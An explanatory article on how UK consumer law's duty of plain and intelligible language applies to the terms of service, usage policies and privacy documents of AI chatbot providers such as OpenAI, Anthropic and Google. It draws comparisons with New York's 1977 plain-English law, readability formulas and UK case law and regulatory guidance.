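# Plain and intelligible language in AI providers' terms of service and usage policies: what UK consumer law requires

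## Background: the duty and the documents AI users accept

In the United Kingdom, section 68 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 (the 2015 Act) requires a business that gives consumers written terms to make them legible and express them in plain and intelligible language. This duty, called the transparency requirement, covers written notices as well as contracts. It applies across industries, so gyms, phone companies and car-hire firms all owe it to their customers.

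Anyone who opens an account for OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini accepts a main contract and, through links in it, other documents. The main contract is usually called the terms of service, though OpenAI calls its own "Terms of Use". A separate usage policy lists what users may not do with the service. Each of these rules, such as OpenAI's ban on using its tools for real-money gambling, is a usage restriction. Data-use terms set out what the provider may do with a user's conversations, files and feedback, including whether it may train AI models on them.

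### Standard-form contracts

All of these are standard-form contracts, which the business drafts in advance and offers to every customer unchanged. Under *The Unfair Terms in Consumer Contracts Regulations 1999* (1999; "the 1999 Regulations"), a term never counts as individually negotiated if the business drafted it beforehand and the consumer therefore could not influence its substance. A business that claims otherwise has to prove it. AI providers do not remove clauses because a subscriber objects, so their terms count as not individually negotiated.

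Few people read such contracts, because a reader who objects to a clause cannot get it changed. They can only go elsewhere, quite possibly to a competitor with much the same clause. The events the clauses cover, such as a suspended account or a refund dispute, also seem remote at sign-up.

Users can also enter the contract without opening the terms. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply to UK residents, they do so by confirming acceptance or by using the service. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) bind people through use in the same way. OpenAI allows users aged 13 and over and requires those under 18 to ask a parent or guardian to read the terms with them.

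Reading the terms would not ensure that users understood them either. Shaaban, Luccioni and Birhane (2026), who analysed the terms of six generative AI services from the perspective of an EU consumer, start from the established finding that people do not understand terms of use well, even though the terms bind them, and may be surprised by what they contain.

### What a ChatGPT user accepts

A UK resident who signs up for ChatGPT enters a contract with OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a Delaware company, while residents of the European Economic Area contract with an Irish one. The main terms cover who may have an account, who owns what the chatbot writes, payment, cancellation, suspension and liability. They also list five other documents that form part of the contract. OpenAI calls these the "key ones to be aware of", so there may be others. OpenAI tells users that the privacy policy does not form part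 of the terms, but that it is important and they should read it.

| OpenAI document | What it governs | Part of the contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of Use (Europe version) | The relationship as a whole | Yes, the main contract |
| Usage policies | What users may not do | Yes |
| Service terms | Extra rules for particular features | Yes, and they prevail over the main terms in a conflict |
| Sharing & publication policy | Sharing content with others | Yes |
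| Service credit terms | Credits for paying for services | Yes |
| Brand guidelines | Use of OpenAI's name and logo | Yes |
| Privacy policy (Europe version) | Collection and use of personal data | No |

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) have sixteen numbered sections, one for each feature or group of features, and several link to further documents. A person who lets ChatGPT make a purchase through its Wallet feature is also subject to the Wallet terms and a Wallet privacy notice. Connecting a credit report adds two more sets of terms, one for financial services and one for credit scores.

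Capitalised words in the Service terms take their meaning from whichever main agreement the user has. Many clauses refer to a "Customer" and its "End Users", which are terms from OpenAI's business agreement that the consumer terms do not define. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), which cover only prepaid and other credits, also rely on the main agreement for definitions and state that additional terms may apply to specific services.

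The main terms are roughly 3,300 words long. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) add about 1,900 and the Service terms about 2,800, which brings the contract to about 8,000 words, not counting the sharing policy, the credit terms or the brand guidelines. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) adds another 5,000 or so. At 240 words a minute, a typical silent reading speed for adults, those four documents take close to an hour to read, and legal text is usually slower to read.

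Users can find the documents without following links by going to OpenAI's *Terms & policies* index, but most of its 38 entries have nothing to do with an ordinary account. Besides the Terms of Use and the usage policies, it lists a UK tax strategy, a modern slavery statement, rules for advertisers and a notice about transfers of OpenAI's shares. Each entry has a helpful one-line description, but newcomers still have to work out which ones matter.

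The documents also change. OpenAI's changelog for its usage policies lists fourteen dated entries since February 2021, the latest for a version that took effect on 20 November 2026. OpenAI updated its Service terms a week before that date and its Europe privacy policy in August. A user who had read every document on 1 August 2026 would have been using ChatGPT under new versions of three of them by December. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice, by email or inside the product, of changes to its terms that materially harm the user's position.

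### What Claude and Gemini users accept

Anthropic has separate consumer terms for the UK. The contract is with Anthropic Ireland, English law governs it, and it consists of the Consumer Terms and the company's usage policy. According to Anthropic's index of its legal documents, the consumer terms cover individual use of the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of the coding tool Claude Code through those plans.

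Users must also comply with a policy on supported countries and with any guidelines or supplemental terms that Anthropic may post on the service. Supplemental terms prevail over the main terms for the service they concern, as OpenAI's Service terms do. Anthropic also asks users in its consumer terms to read the privacy policy. *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarises what each revision changes, so returning users need not compare versions.

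Anthropic's consumer terms refer to an "Acceptable Use Policy", but the linked document is titled *Usage Policy*. This is a small obstacle for readers, though the document's opening line explains that the two are the same. The policy binds everyone who submits anything to the company's models, from people chatting on a phone to businesses building products on Claude. It has three parts: prohibitions for all users, requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for certain other uses such as customer-facing chatbots. Somebody planning a holiday with Claude therefore accepts the same text as a firm connecting it to surgical equipment, and has to work out which parts apply.

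Anthropic revises its Usage Policy every year. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced the current version, in force since 12 November 2026, and described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. For instance, the company combined its rules on deceptive campaigns, previously spread across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, into one section. The Consumer Terms and the Usage Policy together come to roughly 10,000 words.

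Google, by contrast, had no separate contract for Gemini in 2025. Its general Terms of Service, which cover most of what people do with a Google account, also governed the chatbot. A Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy served as the usage policy, and a Gemini Apps Privacy Notice supplemented Google's general privacy policy. Someone who had opened an account for email before Gemini existed was already a party to the main contract.

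### The laws and their wording

New York's plain-English law, passed in 1977, covers agreements made after 1 November 1978. The European Economic Community adopted its directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts in 1993. The UK implemented the directive through *The Unfair Terms in Consumer Contracts Regulations 1994* (1994), in force from 1 July 1995, and replaced these with the 1999 Regulations on 1 October 1999. Part 2 of the 2015 Act replaced the 1999 Regulations on 1 October 2015. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (the 2024 Act) then changed how the authorities can enforce consumer law.

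The two duties have similar aims but different wording. The New York wording below comes from the current text of the law, as given in the New York State Senate's *Requirements for use of plain language in consumer transactions*.

| | New York | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Language | "clear and coherent manner using words with common and every day meanings" | "plain and intelligible language" |
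| Presentation | "Appropriately divided and captioned by its various sections" | Legible |
| Reach | Home leases and consumer agreements, up to $250,000 | Written terms of consumer contracts, and written consumer notices |

New York's law describes the text itself, including the kind of words to use and the need for headings. The UK phrase "plain and intelligible" depends more on the reader, whom the law takes to be the average consumer, a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Neither law sets a maximum sentence length or a minimum readability score, which is a rough measure of difficulty based on the length of sentences and words.

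The 1994 and 1999 Regulations both required "plain, intelligible language" in any written term of a contract, and the wording has barely changed since. The 2015 Act extended the fairness and transparency requirements to terms that the parties negotiated and to consumer notices, which are communications to consumers about rights or obligations, even outside any contract. It also confirmed that enforcers can take action over a lack of transparency. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) lists these changes in an annex to its *Technical note* (2026). The CMA is the UK's main consumer-law enforcer and the successor to the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), which policed the 1999 Regulations. The 2024 Act gave the CMA the power to fine firms for breaches of consumer law without going to court.

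Several related rules are easy to confuse with the transparency requirement. Under the fairness test, a term is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides' rights and duties, to the consumer's disadvantage, and does so contrary to good faith. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. A schedule to the 2015 Act, the Grey List, sets out kinds of term that may be unfair. One is a term that lets a business change the contract unilaterally without a valid reason stated in the contract. This kind was already on the 1994 list.

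Plain language matters to the fairness test because the core exemption covers terms on the main subject matter or the price only if they are transparent and prominent. A provider that words its price clause obscurely therefore exposes that clause to review. Incorporation is a separate question in ordinary contract law about whether a term became part of the agreement at all. A clearly written usage policy could still raise that question if it is two clicks away from the sign-up button.

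The UK duty clearly applies to the terms of service, which are the written terms of a contract with a consumer. Some of the other documents are harder to classify. OpenAI keeps its privacy policy outside the contract, so the duty applies to that policy only if it is a consumer notice. Anthropic addresses consumers and large businesses in a single usage policy. Even if the duty applies to all of these documents, meeting it might not make them understandable. OpenAI could bring every sentence up to the legal standard and still leave a new ChatGPT user with an hour of reading, spread over several documents, for a contract that binds the user even if they read none of it.

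## New York's 1977 plain-English law

New York was the first US state to require plain language in consumer contracts. Its 1977 law gives a consumer a small fixed sum when a contract is unclear but leaves the contract in force.

### Citibank's new loan form

The law grew out of Citibank's decision to rewrite its promissory note, the form on which a customer promises to repay a loan. The bank introduced the new version on 1 January 1975. Felsenfeld, the Citibank vice-president who ran the project, described it in *The Plain English Movement* (1981). Bankers and lawyers first worked out which clauses the bank needed for an ordinary consumer loan and struck out well over half the text. This was hard because the officers who marketed loans and the officers who collected debts often disagreed about what the bank could give up. The team then rewrote what remained with the help of language consultants,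 and professional designers laid it out.

The old note was so long because lawyers had modelled it on commercial contracts, Moukad (1980) explains in *New York's Plain English Law*. A large business deal may justify a clause for every foreseeable event, but Citibank found that it rarely if ever used many of these clauses against consumers. Its old clause on default was a single sentence of 184 words. The bank could demand the whole debt at once if the borrower missed a payment, died, became insolvent or faced a bankruptcy petition, if a court order touched the borrower's deposits, or if the bank deemed itself "insecure". Moukad gives the replacement as "I'll be in default if I don't pay an installment on time." The new sentence is clearer partly because it covers only late payment.

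Citibank launched the note at a press conference with television coverage, and Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, read it into the Congressional Record. Kimble (1992), in *Plain English*, reports that the revised forms halved Citibank's staff training time and improved the accuracy of the information staff gave. According to Felsenfeld, by 1979 the new contracts had led to no litigation and cost the bank no money.

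The first bill to follow in the New York legislature would have required every lender to use Citibank's form for promissory notes. Citibank opposed the bill, and it failed. Assemblyman Peter Sullivan then drafted a broader bill that did not prescribe a form, and the legislature passed it.

### What section 5-702 requires

Sullivan's bill became section 5-702 of the state's General Obligations Law. It covers leases of homes, leases of goods such as a family car, and any other written agreement that a consumer makes for money, property or services mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The original law excluded agreements worth more than $50,000. Lawyers disagreed about whether it covered insurance policies and house sales, which have their own statutes. Moukad thought it safer to assume that it did.

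The law requires drafters to use clear, everyday wording and to include headings. Felsenfeld traced the headings rule to the layout of Citibank's own note and objected that nobody had produced evidence that the rule suited all consumer contracts. Experience in New York suggested to him that some contracts, particularly those written as letters, were less clear with headings.

A business that breaches either duty owes the consumer any actual damages plus a penalty of $50. Other provisions in the New York State Senate's text of the law, which has changed little since 1978, keep that liability small:

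- Penalties in a class action, or in a series of class actions over the same agreement, cannot exceed $10,000 in total.
- A business that attempts in good faith to comply owes no penalty, though it still owes actual damages.
- Consumers cannot sue once both sides have fully performed the agreement.
- A breach does not make the agreement void, and consumers cannot rely on it as a defence when the business sues them.

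A borrower with an unreadable loan agreement therefore still owes the loan and can claim at most $50 plus any loss the bad drafting caused.

The attorney general can also act against a breach under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law. Allen and Vacco (2024), in *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)*, a law firm's note to clients, describe this power as a broad authority over repeated or persistent fraud and illegality in business. Unclear standard-form contracts would probably meet the repetition requirement easily, since the business uses the same wording with every customer. Neither Moukad nor Felsenfeld mentions any such action in the law's first years.

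The attorney general's role was one of several changes the legislature made in 1978, before the law took effect. The amendments dropped the 1977 version's requirement for "non-technical" language, so drafters could keep technical words that people commonly understand. The amendments also exempted any wording that another law requires, because businesses feared they would breach the new law by obeying an older one. Federal law, for instance, required lenders to use the phrase "annual percentage rate". The legislature also made clear that the $10,000 limit applies to all class actions over the same violation taken together.

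Consumers can recover without showing that they misunderstood the contract. At common law a court asks whether the parties agreed, and difficult wording is only one piece of evidence that they did not. Section 5-702 applies to the wording itself, so even a consumer who understood every line of a badly written lease could claim the $50. Moukad compares this to ticketing every driver who runs a red light, which he says prevents more accidents than a heavier fine for the few who crash. New York's Law Revision Commission wanted to deny recovery to consumers whom the language had not misled. It also proposed replacing "coherent" with "comprehensible", which would have made the test depend on the reader's understanding. The legislature adopted neither change.

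### The vague standard and the small penalty

The most common complaint was that "clear and coherent" was too vague. Bar associations and property lawyers were prominent critics. They predicted longer forms, damages against businesses that had honestly tried to comply, and courts overloaded with disputes about whether a word was an everyday one. They also feared that replacing traditional legal terms would mean losing the meanings courts had settled for them.

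Legislators deliberately chose a general standard, which lets a judge consider the particular contract and needs no agency to approve forms in advance. They had an example of detailed rules in the federal Truth in Lending Act, which prescribes particular terms and disclosures for consumer credit. Consumers found its disclosures baffling, and lenders complained about the volume of regulations and about lawsuits over minor infractions. New York's law covers almost anything a household buys, not just credit, so equally precise rules would have been even more complicated.

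Moukad and Felsenfeld both replied to the critics that lawyers routinely work with open-ended standards such as "reasonable" and "good faith". Felsenfeld also doubted that the traditional terms were as precise as their defenders believed. He cited research by David Mellinkoff, a law professor, who found that most cases involving such terms were decided on other issues and did not settle what the words meant. Felsenfeld worried, however, that legislation would lead judges to build up a stock of approved and disapproved phrases until plain English became as rigid as the language it had replaced.

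Other critics complained that the law was too weak. A committee of the New York City bar association argued in 1978 that consumers needed an incentive to enforce their rights, and that the small penalties gave them none. Sullivan had intended the incentive to be weak. He wanted a "climate" in which businesses would write better contracts, without a large number of lawsuits that required judges to assess the writing. He therefore kept the penalties low and did not let successful consumers recover their lawyers' fees, so hardly any consumer would hire a lawyer to recover $50. Felsenfeld thought the decision on fees might be the most important choice of all.

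Actual damages are not much of an incentive either. In *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable*, Blasie (2024) points out that consumers would have little evidence beyond their own testimony that the wording caused their loss, and might need an expert to show that the contract fell short. He adds that a good-faith defence shifts the focus from the reader to the drafter and risks making claims impossible to win.

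### The first cases and the 1979 survey

The first two cases, both reported in 1979, concerned renewal leases for rent-stabilised flats in New York City. No consumer had sued for the penalty in either case. In *Newport Apartments v. Collins* the tenants refused to sign a renewal lease, the landlord began proceedings to remove them, and they replied that they were entitled to a lease in plain English. The Queens housing court rejected this defence because the city's rent code required landlords to renew leases on the same terms and conditions, and the judge thought a landlord could not obey both the code and the plain-English law.

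An amendment to the rent code, published in April 1979, allowed plain-English renewals if the tenant asked for one. The court applied it in *Francis Apartments v. McKittrick*, where a landlord had sued over unpaid rent and the tenant wanted a three-year renewal lease in clear language. The judge held that the landlord had to rewrite the lease, but only because the tenant had asked. Blasie reports that in 1980 an appeal court also required the landlord to rewrite the lease in the *Newport* case. The only remedy section 5-702 mentions is money, so the tenants in these disputes obtained a remedy that its text does not offer.

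Judges also used the law as a guide to clarity in other disputes. In *Gross v. Sweet* (1979), New York's highest court required "clear and coherent language" in a clause freeing a business from liability for its own negligence, and cited a plain-language statute in support.

The best evidence of what businesses did is a survey that the research firm Audits & Surveys published in March 1979, four months after the law took effect. It covered more than 200 retailers, banks, loan associations, credit unions, finance companies and real estate firms. Moukad reports that 75% of those who answered had revised their documents or were revising them. The figure was 97% among savings banks and only 36% among real estate firms. The main reasons businesses gave for not revising their forms included that the forms were already simple or came from a regulatory organisation.

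Most firms finished revising their forms in under three months, and 29% spent less than $1,000, although almost half did not know what they had spent. Most said they would not have made the changes without the law, and a large majority thought the effort worthwhile.

These are firms' own reports that they had revised something and do not show that the new forms were clear. Alan Siegel, whose design firm had worked on the Citibank note, complained in September 1979 that most firms had put technical compliance and self-protection ahead of simplicity. He had a commercial interest in more thorough rewriting, but his complaint fits the survey's finding that the law had prompted most of the revisions. Felsenfeld was more positive, writing in 1981 that businesses had rewritten virtually all New York contracts by the law's start date, but the share of firms that reported revisions in the survey was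 well below that.

Most firms noticed no strong reaction from customers. Felsenfeld admitted in 1981 that he had seen little change in how consumers behaved, and suggested that years of unreadable contracts had accustomed them to not reading. He thought the most important effect was on the clauses. Once a harsh provision was written in plain words, even the business using it could see that it was excessive, and companies with an image to protect removed it.

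New York's law did not produce the predicted flood of lawsuits. A 1988 column published by the State Bar of Michigan reported the same of plain-language laws in general. Moukad took the scarcity of cases in New York as a sign of widespread compliance, while the law's critics would attribute it to the $50 penalty. Felsenfeld conceded that some justified cases might not have been brought. The number of lawsuits cannot show which explanation is right, because there would be few whether everyone obeyed the law or nobody had reason to enforce it.

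### The higher limit since 2018

By the 2010s the law's $50,000 limit excluded many purchases that the law had once covered. Kavanagh (2018), in *Statement from Assemblyman Dinowitz and Senator Kavanagh on Passage of Bill*, gave the examples of remodelling a home and buying an SUV. The state Assembly had passed a similar bill every year since 2014, but the Senate first passed one in June 2018. The bill became law on 28 December 2018 and raised the limit to $100,000 (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2018).

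The next bill raised the limit again, to $250,000. According to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A2653A* (2019), the governor signed it on 11 October 2019, and it took effect 180 days later, in April 2020, for contracts made after that date. The Business Council (2019), which lobbies for New York employers, took no position on it. Neither bill changed the penalties. The $50 figure dates from the 1970s and would be roughly $250 today if it had kept up with prices.

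A later New York law on litigation funding, in which a company advances money to someone who has a legal claim, sets almost the same drafting standard but also specifies who must be able to understand the contract. Under Public.law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 1002*, the contract must use clear and coherent language that enables "the average consumer who makes a reasonable effort" to understand it without professional help. This reader is much closer to the UK's average consumer than anything in section 5-702.

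### Numerical standards and the Flesch formula

Six states had followed New York by 1981: Connecticut, Maine, New Jersey, Hawaii, Minnesota and West Virginia. Connecticut went furthest in answering the complaint about vagueness. Businesses there can meet either a general standard like New York's or a set of numerical limits, which Wetter (1985), in *Plain Language in Pennsylvania*, sets out:

- Words must average fewer than 1.55 syllables.
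- Sentences must average fewer than 22 words, and none may exceed 50.
- Paragraphs must average fewer than 75 words, and none may exceed 150.
- The type must be at least eight points, with section headings in bold twelve-point type.

Connecticut's law let businesses choose between a numerical test, which offered certainty, and a general standard. The choice also helped companies that sold in several states, since they did not have to rewrite a form that already satisfied New York's law. Connecticut's law covered only contracts of up to $25,000.

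Limits of this kind rest on the same idea as the Flesch reading-ease test, the best-known readability score. Rudolf Flesch, who devised it, was also a consultant on the Citibank note. His formula is:

Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score means an easier text, and most texts score between 0 and 100. Citibank's new clause on default is one sentence of 12 words and 15 syllables. The formula subtracts 12.18 for sentence length and 105.75 for word length, which leaves about 89. The old clause starts "In the event of default in the payment of this or any other Obligation" and runs for 53 words and 92 syllables before its first semicolon. If the sentence ended there, it would score about 6. It actually continues for another 131 words, which would put the full clause far below zero.

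| Text or standard | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Flesch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citibank's new clause | 12 | 1.25 | 89 |
| Usual threshold for plain English | 20 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Connecticut's limits on averages | 22 | 1.55 | 53 |
| Opening of Citibank's old clause | 53 | 1.74 | 6 |

Many states apply the Flesch test to insurance policies, often requiring a score of at least 40. Blasie finds that 11% of all US plain-language laws for consumer contracts use a readability score, while 76% describe the required writing in words, as New York's does.

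The formula is easy to apply, but its scores can mislead. Felsenfeld noted that "I went to the park" and "Park I to the went" get identical scores. He added that researchers had devised such tests for elementary-school reading and had not systematically studied how they work on contracts. Drafters who had written to a target score told him that they sometimes had to make a sentence less clear to reach it. Adding a full stop in the middle of the old Citibank opening would raise its score from 6 to about 33 without changing a word. The formula also doesn't measure whether a reader can find the relevant clause, or whether the contract explains its defined terms.

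### Whether the law covers an AI provider's terms

Section 5-702 is still in force, and a paid chatbot subscription fits it fairly easily. The subscriber is a consumer, the agreement is for a service, and the price is far below $250,000. Kavanagh's statement mentions signing up for mobile phone service as a covered contract, and a monthly AI subscription for personal use is very similar. Online terms should also count as written, since under a 2000 federal law a contract does not lose its effect merely because it is electronic. Section 5-702 would not cover someone who subscribes for work.

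Only a "creditor, seller or lessor" is liable for damages and the penalty, and section 5-702 does not define "seller". A company that charges a monthly fee for a service is probably a seller in the ordinary sense. A neighbouring section on lawyers' fees, reproduced in Public.law's *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-327* (2014), defines a seller as a person who "sells or provides" the subject of a consumer transaction. Under that definition, a provider of free accounts would also be a seller.

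However, that definition applies only to its own section. A provider could argue that the legislature chose to include those who merely provide a service there, but not in section 5-702. A user could answer that both sections deal with the same kind of contract and should use "seller" in the same way, or that the user of a free account does give something in return, because the provider may train its models on the user's conversations. The provider has the stronger argument on the text alone, since "seller" usually implies a sale.

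The drafting duties might still cover free accounts, because the sentence that imposes them applies to every written agreement for a service of the right kind and does not mention payment. On that reading, a provider with unclear terms for free accounts would breach the section but owe users nothing, and only the attorney general could act.

The good-faith defence would protect a provider that had really tried to write clearly. OpenAI could point to the descriptions in its index of terms, and Anthropic to the line that reconciles the two names of its usage policy. OpenAI would find it harder to defend the undefined business vocabulary in its Service terms, though one confusing passage does not prove bad faith. The provider would have to show that it tried to comply with the section, which may be difficult for a company that had never considered New York's rule.

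The defence removes only the $50 penalty. Suppose a New York subscriber breaks an unclear usage restriction, and the provider closes the account and keeps the month's fee. The subscriber could claim that fee as actual damages, but would have to prove that clearer wording would have prevented the breach, and would pay any lawyer out of the money recovered. Grouping claims together would not help much with the penalty, because if a million New Yorkers had accepted the same terms, the $10,000 limit would give them one cent each. Terms that choose another state's law or require arbitration would be another obstacle.

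The attorney general would be in a stronger position, because the office can ask a court under section 63(12) to stop repeated illegality and order compensation. The $10,000 limit would not apply, since it restricts only class actions.

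## What the UK standard of plain and intelligible language requires

Neither regulation 7 of *The Unfair Terms in Consumer Contracts Regulations 1999* nor section 68 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* explains what counts as plain and intelligible language. New York's legislature, by contrast, specified that drafters should use everyday words and headings.

The detail of the standard comes from court rulings and the CMA's interpretation of them. The CMA's current interpretation is in *Unfair contract terms* (2026), guidance published on 22 July 2026 to replace a 2015 version. Between the two versions, the courts decided more cases but Parliament did not change the underlying duties. The guidance is not law, and a court could disagree with it, but firms have reason to follow it because the CMA has said it will take the guidance into account when using its new enforcement powers.

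Regulation 7 of the 1999 Regulations required every written term to be in plain, intelligible language. Regulation 6(2) also made this a condition of the core exemption, so a business could keep its price or main subject matter out of the fairness test only if the relevant term met that standard. The leading early case was about the exemption.

### The bank charges case

In 2007 the OFT was investigating the fees that banks charged customers who tried to make payments without enough money in their accounts. Seven banking companies and the Nationwide Building Society replied that the core exemption protected these fees from review. The two sides agreed to take the legal questions to court, where the OFT argued, among other things, that the banks' terms were too unclear to qualify for the exemption.

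In the High Court case *Office of Fair Trading v Abbey National Plc & 7 Ors* (2008), the parties disagreed about what makes a term plain and intelligible. Some of the banks argued that only the clarity of the wording mattered. The OFT argued that a term was plain and intelligible only if it put the consumer in a position to make a fully informed choice. Mr Justice Andrew Smith took a position between the two. He held that the typical consumer must be able to understand both the words and how the term affects each side's rights and obligations. A test of wording alone would make the word "intelligible" redundant.

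He did not accept the OFT's argument that a bank also had to give customers all the information they needed to choose well, or explain how the contract would work in practice. He thought a duty to advise customers would have been a significant change in English contract law, and he found no sign that the drafters of the EU directive behind the Regulations had intended one.

The judge also looked beyond the clauses themselves. Useful headings, bold print and a leaflet that customers read before signing could all make terms more intelligible. A confusing leaflet might mean that the contract had to be clearer to compensate. Terms could also be less intelligible if typical customers could not tell whether a statement was part of the contract.

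The OFT sorted its complaints into seven kinds of uncertainty. Customers could not tell, for example, when the bank would calculate their balance, in what order it would process a day's payments, or how it decided which payments to refuse. One complaint was about unpublished policies of waiving fees, such as HSBC's limit of £60 a day on charges for unpaid items. The OFT's barrister did not press this point, and the judge agreed that the test applies to what the contract provides, not to how a bank behaves under it.

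According to *Bank charges on unauthorised overdrafts to be subjected to fairness test*, a note by the law firm CMS on the 2008 ruling, the judge found the terms largely plain and intelligible but held that the fees were still open to a fairness assessment. Under this approach, a customer might understand every clause and still be unable to work out what a bounced payment would cost. The Supreme Court reversed the holding on fairness assessment in 2009 because it considered the fees part of the price of a package of current-account services.

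### From clear words to understandable consequences

The EU Court of Justice has since required more of businesses. In *RWE Vertrieb* (2013), a German energy company had raised household gas prices under terms that relied on legislation written for a different group of customers. The court held that, instead of only referring to legislation, the company had to tell customers the reason for a price change and how it would be calculated, so that they could foresee changes.

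*Kásler* (2014) concerned a Hungarian couple whose bank had lent them forints but recorded the debt in Swiss francs. The bank converted the loan at its buying rate for francs and the monthly instalments at its higher selling rate. A borrower could understand each sentence of the terms and still not realise that the gap between the two rates made every instalment larger. The court held that terms must be grammatically clear and must also allow the borrower to assess what they will cost.

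In *Van Hove* (2015), a French borrower had insured his mortgage repayments against "total incapacity for work". After an accident, the insurer stopped paying because he could still do an adapted part-time job. The EU court left the final decision to the French judges, but it thought the average consumer might not realise how narrow the phrase's meaning was. It also said that people will be less vigilant about insurance they buy as part of a loan than about insurance they buy separately.

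These rulings still count in the UK after Brexit. According to the CMA's technical note, courts interpreting the 2015 Act must follow EU decisions made up to the end of 2020, though the Supreme Court and some other appeal courts may depart from them. Judges may consider later EU decisions but need not follow them. UK rulings on the 1999 Regulations, such as *Abbey National*, also remain relevant.

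Older and newer rulings conflict on whether businesses must explain how a contract will work in practice. In 2008 the High Court held that they need not, rejecting the OFT's argument. The CMA now takes the transparency requirement to mean that the average consumer must be able to "assess how the contract will operate in practice" and make an informed choice about entering it, which is much closer to the OFT's position. The CMA's reading is stronger, because the 2015 Act implements the directive that the EU court was interpreting in *Kásler*, and the UK's Court of Appeal applied *Kásler* in 2024.

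The CMA illustrates the difference with a term that lets a business vary its price "upon reasonable notice". The words are simple, but customers cannot tell from them how much the price may rise, how often, or why. A readability score would not detect this problem, because "We may change the price upon reasonable notice" scores about 61 on the Flesch test, just above the usual threshold for plain English. A longer clause could be much more useful to somebody deciding whether to subscribe. It might allow one increase a year, cap it at a stated percentage, tie it to a named cost and tell customers how to cancel before it takes effect.

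### The average consumer

Courts judge whether a term is transparent from the perspective of the average consumer. The *Consumer Rights Act 2015* defines this consumer only in its section on the core exemption, but the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Eternity Sky Investments v Zhang* (2024), a case about a personal guarantee, that the same perspective applies to transparency.

The standard is objective, so whether a particular customer understood a term does not settle whether it is plain and intelligible. Courts expect more attention to some contracts than others. People take more care over a mortgage than over a small online purchase, and the CMA cites *Van Hove* as an example of lower vigilance. The CMA says an assessment is likely to consider whether the average consumer would understand the term's meaning and practical effect, whether they had a chance to review the terms before agreeing,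 and whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to have read them thoroughly.

The last of these is awkward for businesses, because judges have accepted that careful consumers often do not read standard terms. In *Office of Fair Trading v Foxtons* (2009), the High Court considered a letting agent's standard term that made landlords pay a sales commission if the tenant bought the property, even if the agent had done nothing to sell it. The judge said that the typical consumer reads all the standard terms in theory, but in practice "even the circumspect one will be unlikely to do so" with much attention. A surprising and burdensome term in the small print was therefore "a trap, or a time bomb" unless the firm pointed it out. In *Zhang*, the Court of Appeal accepted that a reasonably careful consumer making a modest online purchase will often tick the box without reading the terms.

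The average consumer is attentive enough to understand a well-explained term but may well never see it. A business that wants to rely on an unusual term has to write it clearly and bring it to consumers' attention.

### The CMA's drafting advice

The CMA advises that consumers should be able to understand what the terms will mean in practice before they agree to them. Businesses should not assume that customers know how a market works or what regulations provide. They should give the reason for a term and point to related ones, so a clause on ending the contract should refer readers to the clauses on fees and refunds.

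The CMA recommends everyday words in their normal sense and short sentences under descriptive headings. Legal terms such as "indemnity" and "force majeure" need an explanation of what they could mean for the customer. A reference to "statutory rights" needs a summary of those rights, since consumers rarely take legal advice before they sign and are not expected to do their own legal research. Dense text, heavy cross-referencing and elaborate definitions make a contract more likely to fail the standard. So do small type and low contrast, because the terms must also be legible.

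Much of the advice is about what to emphasise. Early termination fees, automatic renewals and complicated pricing should stand out, perhaps in a box or a summary. The CMA warns against highlighting everything, because readers then can't tell what matters. A clause that is hard to understand does not meet the standard just because it is highlighted.

For online contracts, the CMA suggests several techniques:

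- Make the terms available in one click from the home page and readable on a phone.
- Explain a term at the moment it becomes relevant, for instance with a pop-up about personal data when the customer enters some.
- Answer common questions in plain words, without contradicting the contract or replacing it.
- Keep the full terms together in one place, so that people can read them as a whole.

A single click to accept is unlikely to be enough for a surprising or burdensome term, which the business should flag during sign-up. Customers also need a real opportunity to consider the terms before they are bound, and countdown timers that push them to buy before they have read the terms undermine this. If a contract would take unreasonably long to read, the business should supply the key information during the sale, and a cooling-off period may help.

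The CMA's *Unfair contract terms* (2026), a summary of consultation responses with the same title as the guidance, records requests from businesses for sample layouts for phone screens and expandable text. The CMA declined, partly because such designs date quickly and might give firms false certainty. It also declined a request to set out how firms should test whether customers understand their terms, saying that the law is based on principles. It pointed businesses to a British Standards Institution guide and a 2019 government guide on drafting and layout, without endorsing either as a way to comply. A firm that follows all the advice is more likely to be within the law, but no checklist or approved form guarantees it.

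### The OFT's rewritten clauses

The most concrete examples of the standard in use are in the annexes to the OFT's *Unfair contract terms guidance* (2008), which print clauses the OFT had challenged under the 1999 Regulations next to the wording businesses agreed to use instead. One group of clauses illustrates the plain-language duty.

| Subject | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring a membership | "shall not be sold, assigned or transferred by the Member" | "Membership is not transferable." |
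| Damage by the firm's staff | A promise to "indemnify the Customer" for direct damage to property that resulted from negligence | "We will pay for any damage caused by our employees." |
| Ownership of goods before payment | About 500 words of legal jargon | "Goods remain our property until paid for." |
| Late installation | A list of excuses including strikes, floods and acts of God | "The Company will manufacture and install the items within a reasonable time." |
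| Rights under other laws | "The above conditions do not affect your statutory rights." | A statement that the rights concern faulty or misdescribed goods, with places to get advice |

Some of the rewrites changed what the customer was entitled to, as Citibank's had. The second clause in the table originally covered only direct damage to property, and only if someone had been negligent. The new sentence has neither limit. Another firm replaced a 15-month minimum term, which included a 90-day notice period, with a flat 12 months. A complicated rule is hard to write in one short sentence, so firms that had to be brief sometimes simplified the rule itself.

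The "statutory rights" clause shows that the OFT already cared about more than vocabulary. The original was a short, grammatical sentence, but a shopper with a faulty product would have learned nothing from it. Firms also deleted some clauses entirely, including "E & OE" ("errors and omissions excepted") and a provision that the masculine includes the feminine.

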